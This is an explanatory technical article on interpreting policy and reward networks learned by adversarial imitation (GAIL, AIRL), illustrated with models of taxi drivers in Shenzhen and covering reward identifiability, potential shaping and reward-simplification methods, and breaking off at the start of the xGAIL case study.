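# Explaining policies and rewards learned by adversarial imitation

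## What adversarial imitation learns and what an explanation of it is

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of a demonstrator, which is a person or another program that already does the task. Adversarial imitation learning is a family of imitation learning methods that train two neural networks against each other. A policy network chooses actions, and a discriminator scores how closely an action resembles the demonstrator's. After training, the policy network can stand in for the demonstrator, and researchers often treat the discriminator, or part of it, as a reward network, meaning an estimate of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Neither network is readable by a person. Explaining them means turning them into statements such as "this driver avoids the station at rush hour", and then establishing what, if anything, those statements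 are true of.

### A taxi driver looking for a passenger

A taxi driver in Shenzhen, China, has just dropped off a passenger and has to decide which way to drive to find the next one. *cGAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) models this decision as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a sequence of choices. The process has the following parts.

- The **state** is the situation at the moment of choosing: where the cab is, the time of day and the day of the week. With the city cut into 1,934 grid cells and the day into 288 five-minute slots, there are 3,898,944 possible states.
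- An **action** is a move to one of the eight neighbouring cells, or staying put.
- A **policy** gives the probability of each action in each state. In the middle of 3rd Avenue at three in the afternoon, a driver might go east with probability 0.3 and west with probability 0.7.
- A **trajectory** is the whole sequence of states and actions, here from one drop-off to the next pick-up.
- The **reward** is a number for how good an action is in a given state, from the driver's point of view. It might stand for expected earnings over the next hour, or for getting closer to home at the end of a shift.

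Satellite positioning records contain the states and actions but not the reward. With enough records, anyone can estimate the policy at a busy corner by counting. Zhang and colleagues assume that each driver implicitly follows a reward, which is a reasonable modelling choice but also a hypothesis about a human being.

### Cloning the driver, or inferring what the driver wants

Behaviour cloning trains a policy much as one trains a classifier on labelled pictures. For every recorded state, it raises the probability that the policy gives to the action the driver took. It needs no simulator and no theory of what drivers want. But when the policy drives for itself, one wrong turn puts the cab in a street that the driver rarely visited. The policy had few examples to learn from there, so its next choice is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey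 of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, a low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the reward instead. It looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be the best, or the likeliest, thing to do, and derives a policy from that. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as asking why the demonstrator behaves in a certain way, where ordinary imitation asks how. The older versions rely on features that a researcher chooses by hand, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

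$$R(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$$

Here $f(s,a)$ lists the features of a state and action, such as traffic speed, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. The weights already serve as an explanation. A negative weight on traffic volume means that, in the model, this driver dislikes traffic.

Weights that are easy to read can still be misleading. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to one driver twice, first with records from the east of Shenzhen and then with records from the west. The features were time since the start of the shift, traffic speed and the popularity of an area. In the east, where the driver lives, the weights favoured times late in the shift, fast roads and unpopular areas. All three preferences were reversed in the west. About 90% of drivers showed significant differences of this kind between locations.

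The researchers conclude that drivers' preferences depend on place. That may be right, but it seems at least as plausible that drivers want the same thing in both districts, to find a passenger soon without sitting in traffic. This would produce opposite weights on popularity, because a popular area means congestion downtown and customers in the countryside. The fitted weights are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

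Hand-made features also have a more general problem. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the resulting policy is not guaranteed to behave like the demonstrator unless the features can express the demonstrator's true cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). To address this, they replaced the weighted sum with a neural network.

### One round of training

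The method, known as GAIL, is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. In the taxi example, a round of training works as follows.

1. The policy network acts. It drives a simulated cab, drawing each turn from its own probabilities, and the program stores the resulting pairs of state and action.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of those pairs and the driver's recorded pairs. Like any two-way classifier, it learns to give outputs near 1 for the driver's pairs and near 0 for the policy's.
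3. The discriminator's output becomes a reward. In the usual form a pair earns $-\ln(1-D(s,a))$, where $D(s,a)$ is the output, so turns that look typical of the driver earn more.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy network so that it collects more of this reward over whole trajectories. Then the next round begins.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates the loop with discriminator scores for whole trajectories. The demonstrator's trajectory scores 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. After a policy update, the learner's new behaviour scores 0.7. The discriminator then retrains on that behaviour and lowers its score to 0.5. The formula in step 3 therefore gives the same behaviour a reward of 1.20 before retraining and 0.69 after it, although the demonstrator hasn't changed. At any moment during training, the reward network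 measures how the demonstrator differs from the current policy, which complicates reading it as a description of the demonstrator.

In one line, GAIL looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an expectation over the pairs that the policy in its subscript produces. The discriminator raises the first two terms by sorting the pairs correctly, and the policy lowers the expression by making the sorting harder. The last term, the entropy $H$ with weight $\lambda$, favours policies that spread their probabilities over several actions. Ho and Ermon used it in only one of their experiments.

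In this notation an output near 1 means "demonstrator". Papers differ on this convention, and a reader who misses the difference will read an explanation of the reward network backwards. Ho and Ermon used the opposite sign, with high outputs for the learner, and Santana notes that most modern software has since reversed it. *xGAIL* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which tries to explain GAIL models of taxi drivers, uses the original sign in its objective. Zhang and colleagues, who share three authors with that paper and study taxis in the same city, use the modern one.

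The objective can be interpreted using the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less if the problem discounts the future. Ho and Ermon show that with the best possible discriminator, the objective's first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. That divergence is zero only when the two measures are the same. Since each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a perfect match would be perfect imitation.

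For a fixed policy the best discriminator has a simple form:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the policy. If the driver heads east from the station at three o'clock twice as often as the policy does, the output for that pair is two thirds. If the policy matches the driver everywhere, the output is one half everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. Their alternative, AIRL, builds the discriminator out of a learned reward-like function and the policy's own probability of the action, in a form from which researchers can extract a reward after training. The aim, which *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still gives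 as the point that sets AIRL apart from GAIL, is a reward that carries over when the environment changes, for instance when a bridge closes.

### How good the copies are, and who still makes them

If GAIL imitates a demonstrator poorly, explaining the imitation can teach us little about the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained programs as demonstrators. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much simulated practice as training the demonstrators from the true reward.

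GAIL did less well when it imitated human drivers. For each of 3,044 high-earning taxi drivers, Zhang and colleagues withheld the records from 20 much-visited grid cells, trained on the rest, and compared the learned choices in those cells with the real ones. They mainly used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Behaviour cloning averaged 0.66. Plain GAIL averaged 0.69, the same as a version of inverse reinforcement learning with linear features. Their own variant, which pools the drivers and gives the networks each driver's profile, reached 0.50. On a second measure of distance, GAIL did slightly better than cloning, so plain GAIL showed no clear advantage overall. The test covered only single choices in places where the driver had really been, so it did not measure the compounding errors that GAIL is meant to prevent. Even so, the results suggest that an explanation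 of a GAIL model of a taxi driver describes a noticeably imperfect copy of that driver.

The field has meanwhile pursued several approaches to imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis class adversarial methods as a separate branch alongside behaviour cloning and call them highly influential, but also report unstable training and sensitivity to settings. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) notes that cloning is the usual choice in robotics. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) picks four current policies to represent the main families of imitation learning, and none is adversarial.

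Adversarial imitation is still used, for example, to model how people travel. *Group Effect Enhanced Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Individual Travel Behavior Modeling* (2025) builds on GAIL, uses AIRL as a benchmark, and cites the taxi studies as forerunners. Explanations would clearly interest planners, who care about the traveller at least as much as about the program. Yet Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis do not include explaining trained networks in their list of open problems, which ranges from gaps in the training data to safety and the lack of common benchmarks.

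### Why the networks are hard to read

The linear model of the Shenzhen driver had three weights, one for each named factor. The policy network of Zhang and colleagues takes in 125 numbers describing the state: four traffic statistics for the current cell and for each of the 24 cells around it, the time, the day of the week, and the distances to 23 places such as railway stations and hospitals. It combines these numbers in layers, so the effect of one can depend on the values of others, and no single weight represents a dislike of traffic. For example, heavy traffic to the east might raise the probability of going east at noon and lower it at six. Small networks are also hard to interpret. Those of Ho and Ermon had two hidden layers of 100 units, with 10,000 weights between those two layers alone. *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations* (2023) makes the general point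 that neural imitation policies perform well but their decision mechanism is not transparent.

The policy network's output, such as "East, 30%", is easy to understand, but it comes without reasons. A reward network's output is harder to interpret because it has no unit. A score of 0.8 doesn't measure money or satisfaction, and in GAIL it depends on which version of the policy the discriminator last trained against.

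### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes a network's behaviour as a whole, for example by finding the pattern of traffic around the cab that makes "go east" most probable. A local explanation describes why the policy made one decision, such as going east at a particular corner on Tuesday afternoon. Neither can replace the other. Distance to the airport may have decided Tuesday's turn but have no effect during the rest of the week, and a rule that holds on average may fail in the case someone complains about.

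Explanations also differ in when they are made. A post-hoc explanation is made after training and doesn't change the network. It may be an importance map, which is a picture that marks how much each part of the input affects the output. It may also be a surrogate model, which is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to copy the network. Post-hoc methods are convenient because they work on a network that already exists, but the explanation is separate from the network and can misrepresent it.

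The alternative is to design some part of the model to be readable. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy an extra input, a code, and trains it so that another network can recover the code from the behaviour. Different values of the code then correspond to different driving styles, such as overtaking on the left or on the right, and a person can switch between them. The policy is still only partly readable. Someone has to fix the number of codes beforehand and watch the results to find out what each one does, and the mapping from camera image to steering angle remains as opaque as before.

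Finally, an explanation may concern either the policy network or the reward network, and the two explanations can differ. Suppose the reward network gives trips to the airport high scores, but the airport is far away and the drive there earns little. The policy will then seldom go there, so "avoids the airport" is a true description of the policy even though "values the airport" is a true description of the reward.

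### The network, the driver and the reader

The sentence "this driver avoids the station at rush hour" can be a claim that the policy network gives low probability to moves towards the station when its clock input falls within rush hour. Researchers can test this claim by changing the clock input or the distance to the station and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They call an explanation that passes such tests faithful, meaning that it describes what drives the output. For a surrogate model, they usually measure fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the network, ideally on situations not used to build it.

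High fidelity does not establish faithfulness. If rush hour and heavy traffic always occur together in the records, a decision tree can match every output of the network using the time of day, even though the network uses the traffic. A perfectly faithful explanation of a network that learned badly can also be wrong about the real driver, who may queue at the station every evening when the network would not.

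Most readers will take the sentence as a claim about the driver. As such, it should at least predict choices not used in training. A claim about the driver's motives needs more support than that because, as Fu and colleagues stress, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The driver may avoid the station because of short fares, a parking ban or dislike of the queue. If the demonstrator is a program with a known reward, researchers can check the explanation against that reward. With a person, they have to look for other evidence, such as what the driver does when the ban ends.

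Zhang and colleagues thought evaluating the policy network was enough because training couples it with the reward network. This is reasonable for predicting where cabs will go. But they also aimed to learn drivers' preferences, and a policy that matches drivers' behavior well leaves the reward network largely untested as a measure of those preferences.

We can also judge an explanation by whether it helps the people who use it. A new driver wants to earn more, a planner wants to know where to put a taxi rank, and an engineer wants to catch a faulty policy before it goes into service. The explanation succeeds if they do their task better with it than without it, for example if the driver finds passengers sooner or the engineer predicts more of the policy's mistakes. Finding the explanation clear, or feeling more confident after reading it, is much weaker evidence, since a false explanation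 can have the same effect. Usefulness is also different from accuracy. "Stay away from the station between five and seven" may help a beginner even if it simplifies the network and misjudges the driver the network imitates, while a faithful account of all 125 inputs may be of no use to someone driving.

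## What theory says a learned reward network can reveal

A reward network trained on a taxi driver's records outputs a number for any state and action, but that number may not be meaningful. We can derive some of what it can mean from the training objective alone, before drawing an importance map. Most such results assume unlimited records, a network that can represent any function, and training that reaches its optimum.

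### The best GAIL discriminator

For a fixed policy, GAIL's objective splits into a separate term for each state-action pair:

$$\rho_E \ln D + \rho_\pi \ln(1-D)$$

$\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are again the occupancy measures of the driver and the policy, each taken as a share of its own pairs. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $\rho_E/D - \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, which equals zero at $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. The term is concave in $D$, so this point is the maximum.

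Suppose that heading east from the station makes up 6% of the driver's state-action pairs and 2% of the policy's. The optimal discriminator outputs $D = 0.06/0.08 = 0.75$ for that pair, and the usual reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is 1.39, so the policy shifts towards it. Once the pair also makes up 6% of the policy's, the output falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. When the policy matches the driver everywhere, all the driver's pairs earn 0.69, whether the street is a favourite or was taken once by mistake. The reward from a perfectly trained GAIL discriminator therefore doesn't show which of these pairs the driver prefers.

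GAIL's optional entropy term allows a small exception. With a positive weight $\lambda$, the policy at the optimum maximizes the discriminator's expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy. A flat reward would make that policy spread its choices as widely as possible, so if the driver has any habits, the reward can't be completely flat. But its unevenness shrinks roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. Ho and Ermon used the term in only one experiment, with a weight of 0.001, and training noise would probably hide differences that small.

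Real training stops before the match is perfect, and an imperfect discriminator does carry information. Its log-odds show what kind:

$$\ln\frac{D}{1-D} = \ln\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \ln\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The first term compares how often the driver and the policy are in the state, and the second compares what they do there. Suppose the driver is at the station three times as often as the policy, but both turn east half the time. Every action at the station then scores 0.75, including turning west. A report that "the driver likes turning east here" would be false, even though turning east has a high score.

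The scores also don't rank pairs by how much they matter to the driver. A trip to the airport that fills 20% of both the driver's and the policy's time scores 0.5. An alley that the driver uses 0.3% of the time and the policy 0.1% scores higher, at 0.75. The scores could, however, help an engineer find where the policy still fails to copy the driver.

For pairs that neither the driver nor the policy visits, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The network still returns a number, which depends on its architecture and on nearby training examples. Explanation methods that feed the network altered inputs will often rely on such numbers, because many of those inputs describe situations that never occur.

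Limited data is another problem. Ho and Ermon point out that in large environments the records miss most pairs, so a policy that matched them exactly would have to avoid every pair that happens to be missing. Similarly, a discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise the recorded pairs, giving 1 to those and 0 to everything else. In practice, the network's limited size and the length of training prevent this, and neither has anything to do with the driver.

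Fu and colleagues describe a related problem in which a reward network tends to "forget" the signal it gave to earlier policies, so a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward may learn badly. They partly offset this by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds among the discriminator's negative examples. Two networks trained on the same driver can therefore differ because the program kept old samples longer for one than for the other.

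### Potential shaping

Even a reward network that represents a demonstrator's goal may be unreadable, because rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with three positions, A, B and C, earns 1 for entering C, where the episode ends, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

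Potential shaping gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, the rewards in the corridor become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to C (the goal) | 1 | −4.0 |
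| Waiting at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5.0 |

Walking from A to C earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4.0) = 0.9 under the shaped one. In a picture of the shaped reward, however, moving to B would look very good and entering the goal very bad. Waiting at B would look better than entering the goal, because each step of waiting earns −0.5 and entering the goal earns −4. But waiting forever earns a discounted total of −5, so entering the goal is still the better choice.

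This works for any potentials because the added terms cancel along a path. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. Since the agent can't change where it starts, the total reward for each of its options shifts by the same amount. As Fu and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these are the only such changes that preserve the best policy when the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states, are unknown. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the best policy.

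The guarantee depends on the reward network taking as input the state that each action leads to. If the network takes only the current state and the action, the shaping becomes tied to the training environment. Fu and colleagues give an example with a starting state S, from which action *a* leads to state A and action *b* to state B. Returning from A gives a reward of +1, and returning from B gives −1. A shaped reward can produce the same behaviour by giving these rewards one step early, +1 for choosing *a* and −1 for choosing *b*. If the two actions are then swapped, so that *a* leads to B, the shaped reward still favours *a*, and the agent visits B repeatedly. Reversing a one-way street could cause the same problem for a reward learned from a taxi driver. The explanation "the driver values turning left here" would then have reflected the old street plan, not the driver's values.

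### What AIRL recovers

In AIRL, the discriminator has the following form, where $f$ is the learned reward-like function:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)}$$

When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half everywhere, as in GAIL. But $D$ is now one half only if $e^{f}$ equals the demonstrator's probability of the action, so $f$ isn't constant. At the corner where a driver goes east with probability 0.3 and west with probability 0.7, $f$ is −1.20 for east and −0.36 for west.

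Fu and colleagues show that this $f$ equals the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state. It is a legitimate reward in the sense that maximising it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, but it explains almost nothing because it is the logarithm of the policy. If an unrestricted AIRL reward scores west higher than east, this shows only that the driver goes west more often.

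To get beyond this, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. The function $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave $g$ as the reward itself. At the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant. The value of a state is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from that state on. The proof needs the following conditions.

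- The true reward depends only on the state. A driver who dislikes turning back violates this, because turning back is an action.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so the state and action fix the next state. Whether a passenger is waiting at the next corner is partly chance.
- The dynamics are decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to both in one step. Links also chain together, so if the first state is linked to the second and the second to the third, the first is linked to the third. The condition holds if all states are linked.
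- The demonstrator is optimal in a particular noisy sense, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value.

Decomposability ensures that any error in $h$ is the same in every state. At the optimum, $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ must equal $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ for every possible move, where $r$ is the true reward and $V$ the value function. After rearranging, one side depends only on the state before the move and the other only on the state after it. All the states that a given state can lead to must therefore have the same error in $h$. If a chain of such links connects every state, the error is constant and shifts $g$ only by a constant.

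Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state gave a reward. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered that reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after they changed the transition probabilities. When $g$ also took the action as input, AIRL returned a shaped advantage, and the policy trained on it did little better than random choice in the changed environment. The state-only version succeeded even though the transitions weren't deterministic, so the proof's conditions may be stricter than necessary.

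On a harder task, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, against 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for GAIL's original policy. The learned reward clearly contained the goal of moving forward, but it was a worse guide for learning than the true reward.

### A clock breaks the guarantee

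Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, examined the conditions more closely. They consider two sets of states where every move out of the first set leads into the second, and every move into the second comes from the first. Adding a number $c$ to the reward in the first set and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward in the second then changes no decisions.

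A taxi model with a clock in its state can have this structure. If each move takes five minutes, every state at 17:55 leads to a state at 18:00, whatever the driver does. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every state at 17:55 and subtracting 1 from the reward of every state at 18:00 leaves behaviour unchanged, because the loss at 18:00, discounted to 17:55, cancels the gain. States with different clock times are never linked, so decomposability fails.

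A reward network for such a model might therefore assign a very low reward to six o'clock, and no quantity of records could confirm or refute that value, because the driver can't choose what time it is and so never reveals a preference about it. Comparisons between places at the same hour don't have this particular problem. The reward can support the claim that this driver would rather be at the hospital than at the station at six, but not the claim that the driver minds being at the station more at six than at noon.

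Cao and colleagues also found Fu and colleagues' condition imprecise about the role of actions. In an environment with a single action and all transitions possible, every state is linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward because it has no choices. Cao and colleagues instead require that the available actions differ enough in their consequences. Roughly, for any assignment of values to states that isn't constant, some state must have two actions that lead to different expected values. In deterministic environments, this requirement reduces to a corrected version of decomposability.

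They also show that many policies have no state-only reward that explains them. With nine actions, such a reward has to satisfy roughly eight equations for every unknown. AIRL with a state-only $g$ will still return a reward for any driver, and a picture of that reward won't show whether it fits.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. They start from a three-state counterexample in which the middle state leads to itself or to either end state with equal probability, and the end states are impossible to leave. All three states are linked, but the reward remains ambiguous. In place of decomposability they require that

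$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. In effect, there must be just one group of states in which the agent ends up circulating.

The counterexample is useful, but the proposed condition is not enough. The clock model satisfies it as long as the driver's habits don't confine him to one of several separate parts of the city, yet its reward is still ambiguous. The weakness is in the proof, which solves $(\gamma P - I)X = 0$, where the zero is the difference between the learned and the true reward. The proof therefore assumes that the two rewards agree, which is what it is meant to show. Averaging over the policy also discards the differences between the driver's options, which are the relevant evidence.

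The same doubt applies to a follow-up by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. Their analysis draws each row of the transition matrix at random, so an agent could jump from any state to almost any other, whereas a cab can reach only nearby cells in one move. The analysis allows for some obstacles, but in the paper's maze simulations the matrix moved further from the ideal as the barriers grew wider. The paper's conclusion that poor transfer is due to the reinforcement learning algorithm used with AIRL, and not to AIRL itself, therefore seems premature.

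### How much behaviour leaves open

Without the restriction to state-only rewards, the ambiguity is much larger, and Cao and colleagues calculate its exact size. They assume a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy with weight $\lambda$, and they assume that we know the policy $\pi$ perfectly. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

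makes $\pi$ the optimal policy, where $T$ gives the transition probabilities. The function $v$ turns out to be the value function under that reward. The policy determines the reward once we know $v$, but contains no information about $v$ itself.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The Shenzhen model has 3,898,944 states and nine actions, so a full reward function contains 35,090,496 numbers. The nine action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only eight independent numbers per state, or 31,191,552 in all. This leaves one free number per state, almost four million in total. More records would improve the estimate of the policy but would not reduce this gap.

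Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two demonstrators who share a reward together determine that reward up to a constant, if the demonstrators face sufficiently different dynamics or discount the future differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the requirement as a rank condition. Each demonstrator has an unknown value function, which gives two unknowns per state, and the equations must determine all of them except a single shared constant. For taxis, the natural experiment would be to compare a driver's records from before and after a bridge closed, assuming the driver's preferences stayed the same.

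In practice, the two environments also need to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds and the demonstrators are approximately optimal for the learned reward, yet that reward performs very poorly in a new environment. Every reward learned from finite data fits only approximately, so the rank condition alone gives little assurance that the reward will transfer.

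Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to rewards that also depend on an action's outcome. If the demonstrator is noisily optimal in either of two standard senses, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and a second change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same.

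Suppose two taxi drivers head for the station, where each finds a passenger half the time. The first gets a reward of 10 with a passenger and 0 without, while the second gets 5 either way. Both rewards average 5, so the drivers' records look identical even though the first wants passengers and the second likes the station. If a new metro line reduces the chance of a passenger to one in five, the first driver's average falls to 2 and the second's stays at 5. A network whose reward depends only on the state and the action would avoid this ambiguity only because it couldn't represent the difference between the two rewards.

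Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward is transferred to a new environment, it can fit the old data perfectly and still have any average value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Trajectory records also do not constrain the reward on transitions that the demonstrator could never reach. The ambiguity is greater if the demonstrator is strictly optimal instead of noisy, because the records then show which actions are best but not by how much.

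Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity of a data source with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. Computing a policy for the same environment tolerates a great deal, because all the candidate rewards lead to equally good behaviour. Explanation tolerates very little, because a person who looks at the reward to find out what the driver wants will reach a different conclusion for each candidate.

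Asking people to compare behaviours can reveal more than watching them. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, choices between short pieces of behaviour can determine the reward for every possible transition. The result assumes people make mistakes in a precise pattern, more often when the two options are close in value, so their error rates show how strongly they prefer one option. It also requires odd comparisons, such as a single move against doing nothing. Even so, a short interview with the driver might settle questions that years of positioning records leave open.

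### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All these results assume that we know how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. AIRL, for example, treats the demonstrator as noisily optimal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit such models, and without a model the reward becomes much more ambiguous.

A driver who queues at the station every evening and earns less than he would elsewhere may enjoy the company of the other drivers, or he may want money and overestimate the number of passengers. The records fit both explanations, which give him different preferences and different abilities. The extreme case reverses the sign of the whole reward. A policy that is best under one reward is worst under its negative, so a driver who wants money and plans perfectly would produce the same records as one who wants to lose money and always picks the worst option.

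Nobody believes the second account, but we reject it because of what we know about people, not because of anything in the records. Armstrong and Mindermann, in a 2018 paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, argue that a general preference for simple accounts isn't enough to rule out the bad ones either. We have to add assumptions about what people typically want or how they typically go wrong.

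A trained reward network therefore represents systematic mistakes as preferences. If the driver overestimates demand at the station, AIRL cannot represent his false belief, so $g$ will assign the station a higher reward. That reward might predict where he will go tomorrow, but a planner relying on it might not expect him to stop going to the station after telling him the true passenger numbers.

### Comparing and simplifying rewards

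Potential shaping is the part of the ambiguity that researchers understand best, and they have developed tools to deal with it. One is the EPIC distance, which Gleave and co-workers proposed in 2020 to measure how far apart two reward functions are. It treats rewards as the same if they differ only by shaping or by a positive scale factor. The original and shaped rewards in the corridor therefore have an EPIC distance of zero, although their values look almost opposite when compared directly.

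EPIC can check a learned reward when the true reward is known, as in a benchmark. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) notes that without a true reward, EPIC can still compare or group several learned rewards but can't show that any of them is right. If ten networks trained on one taxi driver's data had small EPIC distances to each other, that would be evidence that training was stable, but the networks might still share the same error.

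Jenner and Gleave propose simplifying a learned reward before showing it to anyone. Their method searches through all the shaped versions of the reward and displays the simplest. A small neural network supplies the shaping potentials, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise an objective. One objective is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards with few non-zero entries. Another is the change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method doesn't use the internals of the reward network, so it works with any architecture.

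The result depends on which moves the cost is averaged over. In the corridor, if the average covers only the two moves that lead from A to the goal, potentials of 0.9 for A and 1 for B reduce the original reward to zero on both. The simplest picture is then blank and no longer shows the goal. Jenner and Gleave averaged over all possible moves in their grid environments, where removing the reward along one path raises the cost on other moves. Applying the method only to places a driver actually goes would risk producing a blank picture.

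They first tested the method on rewards that they had shaped deliberately. In a 10 × 10 grid, the original reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and they disguised it with potentials that were either random or based on distance to the goal. The method recovered something close to the original each time, and it also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path. These tests show that the search can undo shaping when shaping is the only problem.

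The method failed on rewards that AIRL had learned from demonstrations in the same grids, and the simplified pictures remained hard to understand and far from the true reward. Rewards learned from preference comparisons also stayed noisy, though the goal was somewhat easier to see. Jenner and Gleave infer that AIRL had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward. Unstable training may be the cause, but the theory suggests that the demonstrations could be too. Demonstrations from a good policy contain few bad moves, so they hardly constrain the rewards for those moves, and no choice of potentials can correct for this.

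The scale of a learned reward is a smaller problem. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, learned clinicians' rewards in the AIRL framework and had to choose a scale for each model before comparing the curves. A steep curve in one plot and a shallow one in another may therefore describe equally strong preferences.

A simplified reward can also mislead readers about what a program will learn from it. Jenner and Gleave point out that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an algorithm may learn different policies from two rewards that are equivalent in theory. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) observe in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a large change in a reward network's output need not change behaviour. An importance map of the reward shows which inputs affect the score, but some of those effects may be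 shaping that never influences a decision.

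## A case study on human data: taxi drivers in Shenzhen

A GAIL reward network mainly reflects where the policy still differs from the driver, so a description of the driver's habits has to come from the policy network. Pan and colleagues designed the xGAIL framework to explain both networks in GAIL models of taxi drivers looking for passengers, but they reported results only for the policy. From those results they drew three conclusions about how drivers in Shenzhen choose where to go.

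### The records and the network

The records come from 17,877 taxis between July and September 2016. A device in each cab stored the time, the position and whether a passenger was on board about every 30 seconds. Pan and colleagues report 51,485,760 points a day, which they probably calculated, since it is exactly 17,877 taxis times the 2,880 half-minutes in a day.

The grid cells, each about a kilometre wide, and the nine actions are the same as in the cGAIL study, but the policy network's input covers a much larger area. It consists of five maps of 15 × 15 cells centred on the cab (1,125 numbers), which extend about seven kilometres in every direction. Four of the maps show the number of pick-ups, the traffic volume, the traffic speed and the waiting time in each cell. The fifth holds the distances to the same 23 places that cGAIL uses.

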